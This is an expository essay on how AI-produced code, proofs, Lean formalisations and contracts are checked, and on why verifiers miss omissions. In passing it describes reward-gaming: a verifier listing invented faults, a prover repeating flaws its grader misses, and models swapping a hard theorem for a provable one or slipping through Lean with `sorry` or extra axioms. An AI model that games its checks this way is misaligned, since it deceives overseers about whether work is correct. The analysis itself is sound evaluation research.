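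### What a test run can settle

Running code shows how it behaves only on the inputs tried. One failing input proves a defect if the expected result is right, but passing inputs don't rule out defects on other inputs. Suppose a reviewer of the online shop objects that the checkout accepts expired discount codes and supplies a fix. If no test or generated input includes an expired code, the original and fixed code both pass with identical outputs, and the filter drops a valid objection.

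Suppose a generated input does include an expired code. The two versions now charge different prices, but running them cannot show which price is right unless someone has written down that codes expire. A program known to be correct could supply the answer, as it did for test suites, but the shop does not have one.

Written requirements can also be wrong. One MBPP task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Its example gives 4 for the input 5, but 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5. A correct program would fail a test based on that example.

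*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) includes a case in which an agent's own test may share the mistake in its code. The agent's change to Django, a framework for building websites, should make it reject any value other than true or false. The agent's code checks whether the value is in the list (True, False), but in Python the number 1 is equal to True, so the check accepts it. The agent's test would miss this mistake if it tried only a piece of text. To avoid relying on the agent's tests, the benchmark removes them and runs the project's official ones.

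Showing reviewers test results helps only if the results bear on the dispute. In that benchmark, according to Farrag, five of six reviewers rejected fewer acceptable changes when they saw the official test results, and two then judged every change correctly. But the same tests had determined which changes counted as acceptable, so the results revealed the correct judgments. When Farrag showed reviewers the results of running the examples in the requirement, false rejection fell by 1.5 percentage points on the audited labels. On the corrected labels, it fell by 0.4 points, which could have been chance. Most disputes probably concerned inputs the examples did not cover.

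A reviewer allowed to run code may still not test the submitted program. Farrag let OpenAI's Codex agent review 300 HumanEval programs with Python available. It ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own corrected version. Running the correction can show that it works, but not that the submitted program fails. The agent accepted none of the faulty programs but rejected 18% of those labelled correct, compared with an average of 9% for the six models without tools. It was also a different model from those six, so its higher rate may have nothing to do with how it used Python.

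Sometimes the test is wrong. In Agarwal's work on wolfSSL, another encryption library, a test appeared to confirm that the library leaked a secret value, but the value it detected was one the test had computed. Running the test on a repaired library would have exposed the mistake, because the "leak" would still have appeared.

*CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026) adds a second control. A valid objection should disappear when someone repairs the defect it describes and remain when someone changes an unrelated part of the program. The system applies this idea to scores from a trained model. Given a faulty program and its repaired version, it identified the faulty one in 77% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Both controls would also work with real test runs, but neither Agarwal's procedure nor Jin and Chen's filter includes the second.

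Jin and Chen suggest requiring a reviewer to name the exact part of the requirement that the program violates and an input on which it fails. An auditor could then run the program on that input before looking at any fix. If the reviewer can name an input but no requirement, as with an expired code that the shop's rules never mention, a person has to decide what the program should do.

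## Mathematical proofs graded by language models

A reviewer can run a disputed program, but not a proof written in ordinary language. Proof checkers such as Lean can check a proof only after someone translates it into a formal language, so many systems have a language model grade the text directly. Some use two passes, in which a proposer lists faults in the proof and an auditor then deletes any that do not exist. An omission in this setting is a fault in the proof that the proposer did not list.

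### A short proof with a missing case

Suppose a model has to prove that if an integer n is not divisible by 3, then n² − 1 is. It writes:

> Let n = 3k + 1 for some integer k. Then n² − 1 = 9k² + 6k = 3(3k² + 2k), which is divisible by 3.

The algebra is correct and the claim is true, but the proof is incomplete because it omits numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, such as 5. Trying examples would not expose the gap, because 5² − 1 = 24 is also divisible by 3. A grader has to work out which numbers the claim covers and check that the proof covers them all.

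A grader may also fill a gap in a proof without reporting it. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Olympiad proof with an incomplete case analysis. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B supplied the missing justification itself and accepted the proof. It caught the gap when a different prompt told it to try repairing the proof and to reject any that needed repairs.

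### Rewarding a verifier for real faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write proofs and find faults in them. They began with the fault-finder, which they call the verifier:

1. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors or omitted details 0.5, and one with a fatal error or serious gap 0.
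2. The verifier read a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It listed the faults it found and then gave a score.
3. Training rewarded it for matching the mathematicians' score.

If s is the mathematicians' score and s′ the verifier's, the reward was

R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

R_format is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The formula does not depend on the faults the verifier lists. If the mathematicians give the example proof 0.5, a verifier that also gives it 0.5 receives the full reward, even if the only fault it lists is that the factorisation is wrong. Training can therefore produce a verifier that scores proofs well but lists faults that don't exist.

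To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added an auditor, the "meta-verifier". Mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's reports, and the meta-verifier learned to reproduce their ratings. It checks whether each listed fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. Its rating, R_meta, is 0 if every listed fault is false and 0.5 if only some are. The verifier's new reward was

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

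The next table applies both formulas to the example, assuming that the correct score is 0.5 and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Verifier's report | Its score | Reward for the score alone | Reward with the fault check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder 2 is missing | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The factorisation is wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both objections | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No faults | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the new reward, the reports' average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation. The meta-verifier assigned these scores, and the verifier had just trained to earn high scores from it, so some of the gain may come from the meta-verifier's mistakes.

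The verifier apparently invented fewer faults, but its scores were only as accurate as before. Shao and colleagues do not report what share of the real faults it listed, so there is no evidence that it got better at finding them.

### Faults the verifier never lists

Under the meta-verifier's instructions, a report that lists no faults counts as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. Omitting a fault therefore lowers the verifier's reward only if it leads to the wrong score. If a proof has three fatal faults, a verifier that lists one of them and gives a score of 0 earns the full reward, so it has no incentive to look for the other two.

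The fault check may even discourage the verifier from reporting a small fault it is unsure about. Let q be the probability that a proof has a minor fault and deserves 0.5, and suppose that it is otherwise perfect. The expected rewards are:

| Verifier's choice | Score alone | With the fault check |
|---|---|---|
| Report the fault and give 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5q | q |
| Report nothing and give 1 | 1 − 0.5q | 1 − 0.5q |

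Reporting a small fault increases the expected reward when q is above 1/2 under the first reward, but only when q is above 2/3 under the second. For a fatal fault, the threshold is 1/2 under both. It is unknown whether the trained verifier became more reluctant to report small faults.

A fault that the verifier misses can also affect the model that writes the proofs. That model has to assess its own proof, and its reward is

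R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the product of R_score and R_meta for the self-assessment, with the verifier's score as the standard. If the verifier gives a flawed proof 0, the writer receives 0.24 when its self-assessment reports the flaw and nothing when it rates the proof correct. If the verifier misses the flaw, the same false rating receives 1, so training teaches the writer to repeat the mistake.

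The missed fault can then enter the verifier's own training data. To label new proofs automatically, the verifier analyses each one several times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms no fault, the proof receives a label of 1. A proof with a missing case that every analysis overlooks can therefore become a training example of a perfect proof. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no figures.

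The finished system still produced many correct proofs. For each problem, a single model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. In each later round, it wrote eight revisions of each of the 64 best proofs, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians judged that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. But they read only the highest-scoring proof for each problem, too few to show how often a flawed proof passes all 64 checks.

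A reward can penalize omissions if the auditor has an independent list of faults. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians marked the faults in each proof, and a meta-verifier compared the verifier's report with that list, so a report that missed the fatal fault got a low rating. Compared with rewarding only the verdict, this reward raised the share of flawed proofs that the verifier rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%, and the verifier also accepted slightly more correct proofs. The test had only 94 proofs, so the gain amounts to a few proofs at most.

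### Huang and Yang's Olympiad pipeline

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, tested their pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 in turn, without training them further. In each test, one model performed every stage. The last column shows what the model would have to detect in the example at each stage.

| Stage | Task | What it has to notice |
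|---|---|---|
| 1. Solution | Write a rigorous proof or an honest partial result | n can leave a remainder of 2 |
| 2. Self-improvement | Review and improve the draft | The draft covers only remainder 1 |
| 3. Fault report | Check every step and list faults without repairing them | The proof covers only remainder 1 |
| 4. Review of the report (optional) | Delete mistaken objections | Nothing else in the proof covers remainder 2 |
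| 5. Correction | Revise the proof and return to stage 3 | For n = 3k + 2, n² − 1 = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) |
| 6. Acceptance | Accept the proof if it passes five checks | Any gap that remains, in at least one check |

Stage 4 is needed because stage 3 can report a gap that isn't there. Suppose the proof had begun, "Replacing n by −n if necessary, let n = 3k + 1." That version would be complete, because n and −n have the same square, and −n leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 whenever n leaves 2. A complaint about a missing case would be a false alarm, and the reviewer would have to understand the substitution to delete it. However, stage 4 cannot help if stage 3 misses a real gap.

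With each of the three models, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025. When the models chose the best of 32 attempts, they scored between 21.4% and 38.1%. Huang and Yang compared only these two set-ups and did not remove stages one at a time, so their results do not show how much each stage contributed. They write that the verifier rarely misses critical errors and that a few more runs would very likely catch the rest, but they base this on experience and give no counts.

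The pipeline failed with all three models on the sixth problem, where the task is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a grid while leaving one square uncovered in each row and column. Gemini's attempt assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares. A tile can be to the left of one row's uncovered square and to the right of another's, so this proof was also missing a case.

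Other studies partly make up for the missing ablations. Huang and colleagues, a different group, built a similar loop with Gemini 3 Pro and changed only the verifier. On the same six problems, the model scored 13 of 42 points without the loop and 17 with twelve checks of the whole proof. It scored 22 when the checks started with the whole proof and moved to smaller and smaller pieces, which also used 25% fewer tokens. The design of the fault report seems to matter, but six problems is a small sample, and the score on one of them fell from 6 to 4 with either verifier.

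Barkallah and colleagues' method rewrites a proof as separate blocks, each with its premises and conclusion, and checks the blocks one by one. A final pass then reviews the objections. In an ablation on competition proofs, removing that pass worsened the trade-off between finding errors and raising false alarms.

The rewriting could help reveal missing cases. In the example, one block would have the premise n = 3k + 1, while the claim covers every n not divisible by 3, so the mismatch would be easier to see. In the test with 24 known errors, one run of this method found 66%, compared with 54% for one run of an ordinary judge, at almost the same precision.

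### Missed errors and false alarms

Kong and colleagues' benchmark is among the strongest tests of proof grading so far. It has 888 AI-written proofs for problems from undergraduate to doctoral level. Mathematicians marked the faults in each proof and separated fatal errors from those a small correction would fix. The models did not see the experts' analysis.

| Model | Correct proofs rejected | Flawed proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
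|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21.1% | 26.7% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but in about a quarter of those rejections the reasons it gave did not match the experts'. In a pipeline like Huang and Yang's, the next stage would then try to repair the wrong step.

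Of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted in the error analysis, 74 contained reasoning errors such as unjustified leaps. Another 25 had structural errors, a category that includes incomplete arguments. When GPT-5.5 wrote proofs itself, only two of its 94 failures were structural, so a model that seldom leaves its own arguments incomplete can still overlook gaps in another proof. In 94 of its 95 false alarms, GPT-5.5 was too strict, for instance by objecting when a proof omitted details that mathematicians usually leave out.

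These rates probably don't apply to ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues kept only proofs on which one AI verifier gave conflicting verdicts across repeated runs. This made the benchmark harder, but it probably also removed flawed proofs that the verifier accepted every time. The benchmark may therefore contain too few of the errors most relevant to shared blind spots.

In a smaller test of partial credit, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, 2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to USA Mathematical Olympiad problems, and experts marked the solutions from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. Two experts agreed at 0.76. Every model agreed with the experts at below 0.70 when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them.

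The models also erred in different directions. With the reference and marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.35 points too many on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few. Taking the most common mark from 16 attempts made the marks more stable but changed these averages by less than 0.1 points, so it did not correct lenient or strict grading.

### When one objection rejects a proof

Because models accept so many flawed proofs, some systems reject a proof if any one of several graders objects. Each additional grader makes the system reject more flawed proofs, but also more correct ones. Requiring every reviewer to accept a bug report had the same effect.

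Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, measured both effects on 1,000 Olympiad proofs that experts had marked. Three inexpensive open-weight models graded each proof against a reference solution, and only the rule for combining their verdicts changed. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Rule | Flawed proofs accepted, of 659 | Correct proofs rejected, of 341 | Wrong verdicts |
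|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three accept | 107 | 30 | 137 |
| All three accept | 45 | 76 | 121 |

Compared with the majority rule, the strict rule prevented 62 wrong acceptances and caused 46 wrong rejections. It made fewer mistakes overall mainly because two thirds of the proofs were flawed. At the same error rates, it would make more mistakes than the majority rule if fewer than about 59% of the proofs were flawed. A team might still prefer it then if publishing a false proof would be much worse than rechecking a good one.

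Kong and colleagues found a better tradeoff by running one specially trained verifier eight times on each proof. Requiring all eight passes to accept lowered wrong acceptances from 23.0% to 15.0% and raised wrong rejections only from 18.6% to 20.6%. But the verifier was trained from the model whose inconsistent verdicts determined which proofs entered the benchmark. Repeated passes help most when a grader notices a fault on some attempts and misses it on others, so the gain may be smaller on other proofs.

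Different prompts can catch more faults than repeated runs of one prompt. Naik and colleagues found 12 prompts for GPT-OSS-120B that together identified the fault in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, while the strictest prompt alone identified 108. They had searched for the prompts on those same 140 proofs, so the prompts would probably catch a smaller share of faults in new ones. Some prompts rejected as many as 37.3% of correct proofs, and rejecting a proof whenever any prompt rejects it would reject at least that many. For grading, the researchers used a revised set of 12 calls and accepted a proof if at least eight approved it. This accepted fewer flawed proofs and rejected fewer correct ones than a single prompt did.

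The number of rejections counted as wrong depends partly on how accurate the human marks are. In Huang and colleagues' study, many of Gemini 3 Pro's disputed rejections were justified, as with GPT-5-mini. Eight of the ten proofs contained a critical error that the graders had missed. In Kong and colleagues' benchmark, however, nearly all of GPT-5.5's disputed rejections were too strict. A stricter rule may therefore look worse than it is on some sets of proofs but not others.

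*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a research system that judges objections by their content, not by how many reviewers raise them. Several reviewers read the whole finished proof and look for omitted cases and other faults. The system then merges duplicate objections. One concrete fatal defect, such as the missing n = 5 case in the example, is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers approve it.

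## Formal proofs and problems that ask for every solution

A language model can overlook a missing case in a written proof. In Lean, the missing case remains an open goal until someone proves it. Writing and checking a Lean proof takes three steps:

1. A model writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, for example that for every integer n, if 3 does not divide n, then 3 divides n² − 1.
2. It writes commands such as "split into cases by remainder". Lean expands them into a formal proof, in which each inference follows from a rule, a definition or an earlier theorem, and reports any goals that are still open.
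3. The *kernel*, a small program at the core of Lean, checks every inference in the finished proof and rejects the proof if any of them fails.

The flawed proof of this theorem in the earlier example began with "let n = 3k + 1". Lean would require a proof that such a k exists, and no such k exists when n = 5.

Here the model is the proposer and the kernel is the auditor. The kernel is ordinary software, so it shares no weights or training data with the model. Unlike an auditor of a bug list, it can also detect omissions, because the theorem determines in advance what the proof has to cover. A correct kernel rejects an invalid proof every time, so repeated attempts can't get one through, as they eventually can with a language-model checker.

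Kernels can have bugs, however. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions one that meant Lean could accept a proof of something false. A model can also use simpler loopholes, such as the keyword `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a step without proof, or an added axiom that assumes what the model should prove. Lean can expose both by listing the axioms behind a theorem.

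### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check whether that statement is what the author meant. Small changes to the example show the difference:

| Formal statement, for every integer n | Provable? | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| If 3 does not divide n, then 3 divides n² − 1 | Yes | None |
| 3 divides n² − 1 | No, since n = 3 gives 8 | Dropped hypothesis |
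| If n = 3k + 1 for some integer k, then 3 divides n² − 1 | Yes | Leaves out numbers with remainder 2 |
| If 3 does not divide n and n = 3k for some integer k, then 3 divides n² − 1 | Yes | No number meets both conditions |

In the third row, the statement omits the case that the original proof missed. The flawed argument is therefore a complete proof of this statement, and the kernel accepts it.

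Dropping a hypothesis from a claim about every number often makes the claim false, so someone may notice the omission when they can't find a proof. Dropping a condition from a claim that something exists makes the claim easier to prove. For example, "There is an even prime greater than 2" is false, but "There is an even prime" is true, because 2 is both even and prime.

People can miss a dropped hypothesis too. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI translation of the claim that a group of matrices contains the identity matrix. The Lean version required the set to be closed under products and inverses, but it did not require every matrix in the set to have an inverse. In ordinary mathematical writing, closure under inverses seems to imply that the inverses exist. But Mathlib, Lean's main library, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as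 zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the Lean version's conditions without containing the identity. One of three human reviewers and one of two AI judges still gave this translation 10 out of 10.

Changing the order of the quantifiers in a statement can also make it trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum, meaning that there is one point where the function's value is at least as high as at every other point. A translation with the order reversed requires only that for each point there is some point where the value is at least as high, which is always true because that can be the same point.

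A model under pressure to finish a proof may change the statement to one it can prove. The instructions in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbid this and tell the model to leave a hard proof open instead: "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." Someone still has to check whether the model followed these instructions.

### Checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis

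On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at inputs with a real part of ½.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) separates checking the statement from checking the proof. Mathlib already contained the statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Volunteers put it in a short file of its own, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people then compiled the code, and several proof checkers, some written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Together, these checks showed that the theorem was right without anyone having to read the 17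 million lines of code.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) explains that Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of these checks with Claude Code. The proof was also made with Claude, but this overlap does little harm here because the verdicts came from the proof checkers and other people could repeat the runs.

The release also proves theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. It supplies its own statements of these theorems instead of taking them from Mathlib, so they needed a closer reading. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes one clause at a time to see what each one excludes. In two of the three statements, changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would include actual zeros with real part 0, making the statement false.

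This test complements the kernel's check. A theorem about every object of some kind is false if it lacks a condition it needs, so it has no proof. An unnecessary condition makes the theorem weaker than it should be, and removing clauses one by one can reveal it. Neither test catches a wrong definition.

Definitions matter more for VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI both proved on 23 November. The theorem concerns polynomials that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute. If the Lean definition of a circuit left out multiplication by mistake, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's release had about 73,000 lines of Lean and that its repository stated that no human mathematician had checked the proof. The kernel checks the inferences, so a human reader's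 time is best spent on the definitions and the final statement.

Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) in OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers did not state the theorem claimed in the corresponding paper.

Sometimes only AI models check whether a formal proof matches the printed one. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long any program must take to solve certain logic problems. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one, and that these reviewers were instances of the models that wrote it. Lean therefore checked the inferences independently, but no independent reviewer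 compared the Lean proof with the paper.

### When Lean confirms the theorem but not the written proof

Even when a Lean statement is faithful to the original, a valid proof of it does not show that the written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof, so the Lean check did not reveal the error in the original.

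In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the mismatch between the paper and the Lean code is subtler. To bound m derivatives of a certain function, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean results use m + 5. The Lean code proves the theorem in a slightly different way, so it does not confirm that step of the paper. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the step is wrong.

They also argue that faithful translation of arbitrary mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. That result concerns the worst case and gives little indication of how often current models mistranslate ordinary theorems.

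### How often translations into Lean are faithful

Zhang and colleagues measured this on 227 statements from university textbooks. The models translated the statements but did not prove them. A translation was accepted if it compiled in Lean, meaning it was well formed, and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. For the two newest models, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

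| Translator | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected | Rejections that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 54 | 45 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 198 | 131 | 67 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 214 | 189 | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 218 | 189 | 29 | 3 |

People judged the rejections in the second row. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged those in the other rows, so Opus reviewed its own translations. This AI review missed about one error in six on rejections that people had also judged. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted from the two newest models, so the last column gives a minimum for their errors. Still, these two models seem to mistranslate textbook statements much less often than the older ones.

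Compiling checks only a translation's form, so a proposer that works towards it can still get the meaning wrong. When the older model, GPT-5.2, could see Lean's error messages and try again, without any other tools, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203. The number accepted rose from 45 to 127, but the number that compiled and failed the faithfulness test also rose, from 9 to 76. Across all the set-ups with error messages, 82.9% of translations were accepted when the model needed one or two steps, and 11.5% when it needed 19 to 24. Harder statements probably took more steps, but a long series of repairs is still a reason to reread the statement.

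The table also shows that as proposers improve, a larger share of an auditor's rejections are false alarms, as in reviews of mostly correct code. If a judge accepts 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of faithful ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of translations are wrong, but only 8% are correct when 1% of translations are wrong. Most of what a judge rejects from a newer model can therefore be good work, even if the judge was useful for an older model and its error rates have not changed.

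### Judging an old formula or translating afresh

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) compared examining a suspect translation with translating the sentence again. The sentences were translated into first-order logic, a formal notation for words such as "all", "some" and "if". FOLIO contains short stories with conclusions, and MALLS contains single sentences with formulas written by GPT-4.

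Two people with training in logic found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the 275 FOLIO entries and 42% of the 100 MALLS entries they checked. In one MALLS entry, the sentence means that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but the formula means that every relaxing vacation includes them. Many other sentences were ambiguous, for example because "either … or" may or may not allow both.

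Three language models then worked in two pipelines. In the first, the model judged the existing formula and corrected it if necessary. In the second, it discarded the old formula, translated the sentence again, and then judged and corrected its own translation. In both, it answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and a simulated human reviewer fixed the most doubtful entries first. The table shows the share of entries the reviewer had to check before 90% of the dataset was correct. The last two rows use Gemma 4, the best of the three models, with its best prompt for each pipeline.

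| Starting point | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Old formulas, random order | 76.5% | 76.2% |
| Gemma's fresh translations, random order | 61.3% | 28.6% |
| Gemma's fresh translations, after judging | 22.8% | 9.4% |
| Old formulas, after judging | 16.9% | 1.0% |

Across all models and datasets, a "yes" was right 93.3% of the time for existing formulas and 84.3% for fresh translations. The first figure is somewhat inflated because a third of the combinations used a control dataset without wrong formulas, where every "yes" was automatically right. Without those combinations, it is about 90%. With GPT-4o mini's best prompts on FOLIO, however, the fresh translations needed less human review than the existing formulas.

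Starting afresh usually did worse than reviewing the old formulas, even though more than 40% of them were wrong and seeing a proposal first might make a reviewer more likely to accept a wrong formula. The likely reason is that a model that starts afresh judges its own translation, and if it misreads a sentence once, it may do so again. When a model accepts an old formula, two different sources agree.

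The experiment doesn't show that anchoring is harmless, because the pipelines also differ in who wrote the formula under review. A fairer test would have the same model judge the same formula with and without first writing its own translation. In the first pipeline, prompts that urged caution or told the model to assume the formula was wrong did worse than neutral ones.

Fox and colleagues' clinical-note checker listed the facts before it saw the note. This fresh start helped because the checker kept the note and compared its list with it. The second pipeline discarded the old formula. A team could instead keep both formulas, use a logic solver to test whether they are equivalent, and send any disagreements to a person.

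### Finding every solution of x³ = x

Problems that ask for every solution show most clearly how checking for completeness differs from checking for minimality. Suppose a model has to find every real number x with x³ = x. It divides both sides by x, gets x² = 1, and answers 1 and −1. Substituting them into the equation confirms both, since 1³ = 1 and (−1)³ = −1. But the answer omits 0, which the model lost when it divided by x.

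No amount of substitution into the listed solutions will reveal this. Showing that nothing is missing takes a separate argument:

x³ − x = x(x − 1)(x + 1) = 0

A product of real numbers is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so x must be 0, 1 or −1. Lean treats the two duties as separate statements:

| Statement, for every real number x | Provable? | What a proof would show |
|---|---|---|
| If x is 1 or −1, then x³ = x | Yes | Every listed solution works |
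| If x³ = x, then x is 1 or −1 | No, because of 0 | No solution is missing |
| If x³ = x and x is not 0, then x is 1 or −1 | Yes | No nonzero solution is missing |
| x³ = x exactly when x is −1, 0 or 1 | Yes | The list is correct and complete |

The third row is another example of an added hypothesis. Dividing by x is valid only if x is not 0, and a model that adds this condition to the theorem gets a valid proof of an incomplete answer.

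A limit on the number of solutions can sometimes replace the second argument. A cubic equation has at most three real solutions, so a list of three different numbers that pass substitution must be complete, but a list of two might not be. Completeness also depends on which numbers are allowed. In arithmetic modulo 6, where only the remainder after division by 6 counts, all six numbers satisfy x³ = x. The factorisation still holds, but a product can be zero there even when none of its factors is zero, as with 2 × 3.

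*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) bases its classification of checks on this limit. Substitution and sampling can show that proposed answers hold, but they "cannot prove that no candidate was missed". In one example, a model answered only a = 2 when the correct answers were 0 and 2, and the answer passed the substitution check. A solver that computed the whole set and compared it with the model's answer would have rejected it.

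Yin's procedure asks three questions. Who or what supplies the standard for the check? Does a pass guarantee that the listed answers are correct, or also that none is missing? If it guarantees that none is missing, for which problems does this hold? The answers place a check on a scale from L0 to L5. For the answer "1 and −1", four of the levels work out like this:

| Check | Level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
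| The model states that it has checked its answer | L0 | Pass |
| A rule taken from the question, such as that every answer must be a real number | L1 | Pass |
| Substitution into the equation | L2 | Pass |
| A solver finds all solutions and compares the sets | L3 | Fail |

L4 covers a whole class of problems, as proof systems do. L5 would cover every possible property, which Yin argues is impossible. One system can have different levels for different claims. The Lean kernel is at L4 for the claim that a proof is valid, but if a model wrote the theorem and nobody else checked it, the claim that it is the right theorem is only at L0.

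Yin calls the limit of substitution definitional because it follows from what substitution is. Yin leaves to future work how often it causes real errors and how much moving from L2 to L3 would help. Yin's experiment showed no gain. On 20 mathematics problems, a system that split each problem into parts and verified them solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the same model without the system solved all 20 each time. The model often split the problems incorrectly, so the verifier checked the wrong questions. Harder problems would make a better test, since no verifier could have improved on the model's perfect score.

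An L3 check also requires a problem that software can solve completely, such as a polynomial equation of low degree. Yin argues that open-ended work such as medical diagnosis and legal analysis has no equivalent. A check of such work can be complete only relative to fixed rules, and those rules may be incomplete.

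## Contract drafting, legal citations and document review

A contract is complete if it contains every term the parties agreed on and every clause the law requires, and minimal if every clause traces to an instruction or a legal need. Software cannot compute every clause a contract needs, as it can compute every solution of x³ = x. Lawyers have the same two duties when they cite cases in court and when they search a company's files for evidence. Of these three tasks, only the file search has an established way to estimate what is missing.

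### A supply agreement with two conflicting clauses

Suppose a bakery and a mill have agreed on four points by email. The mill will deliver 1,000 pounds of flour a week at a fixed price. Its liability will not exceed $20,000. It will pay for all losses that contaminated flour causes, and it will warn the bakery before it starts processing nuts. The proposer drafts an agreement from a checklist of common headings: goods and price, exclusivity, liability, product safety and governing law. The auditor then looks for the source of each clause.

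| Clause in the draft | Source | Auditor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The mill delivers 1,000 pounds a week at a fixed price | Emails | Keep |
| 2. The bakery buys flour from no other mill | None | Delete |
| 3. The mill's total liability is at most $20,000 | Emails | Keep |
| 4. The mill pays all losses from contaminated flour | Emails | Keep |
| 5. Ohio law governs the agreement | Legal need | Keep |

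The nut warning is missing because the checklist has no heading for it, and the auditor only traces clauses back to the emails. Tracing each point in the emails forward to the draft would expose the omission. Neither check would show that the agreement doesn't cover a failed harvest, because nobody has mentioned one.

Clauses 3 and 4 each have a good source, but they conflict. If a contaminated batch costs the bakery $60,000, one clause limits the mill's payment to $20,000 and the other requires the mill to pay the full amount. An auditor that can only delete clauses would have to remove a term the parties agreed to. The right step is to ask the parties whether the limit applies to contamination and write the answer into clause 3.

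Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, tested whether models find conflicts between sections of a document. Each of four long documents contained four conflicts. For example, a licence agreement capped compensation in one section but left it uncapped for data breaches in another. Either one agent read the whole document, or five agents read separate sections and the system combined their reviews. The nine model configurations, out of ten, that could do the task alone found 62% to 79% of the conflicts when one agent read everything, and 0% to 26% when five agents split the document.

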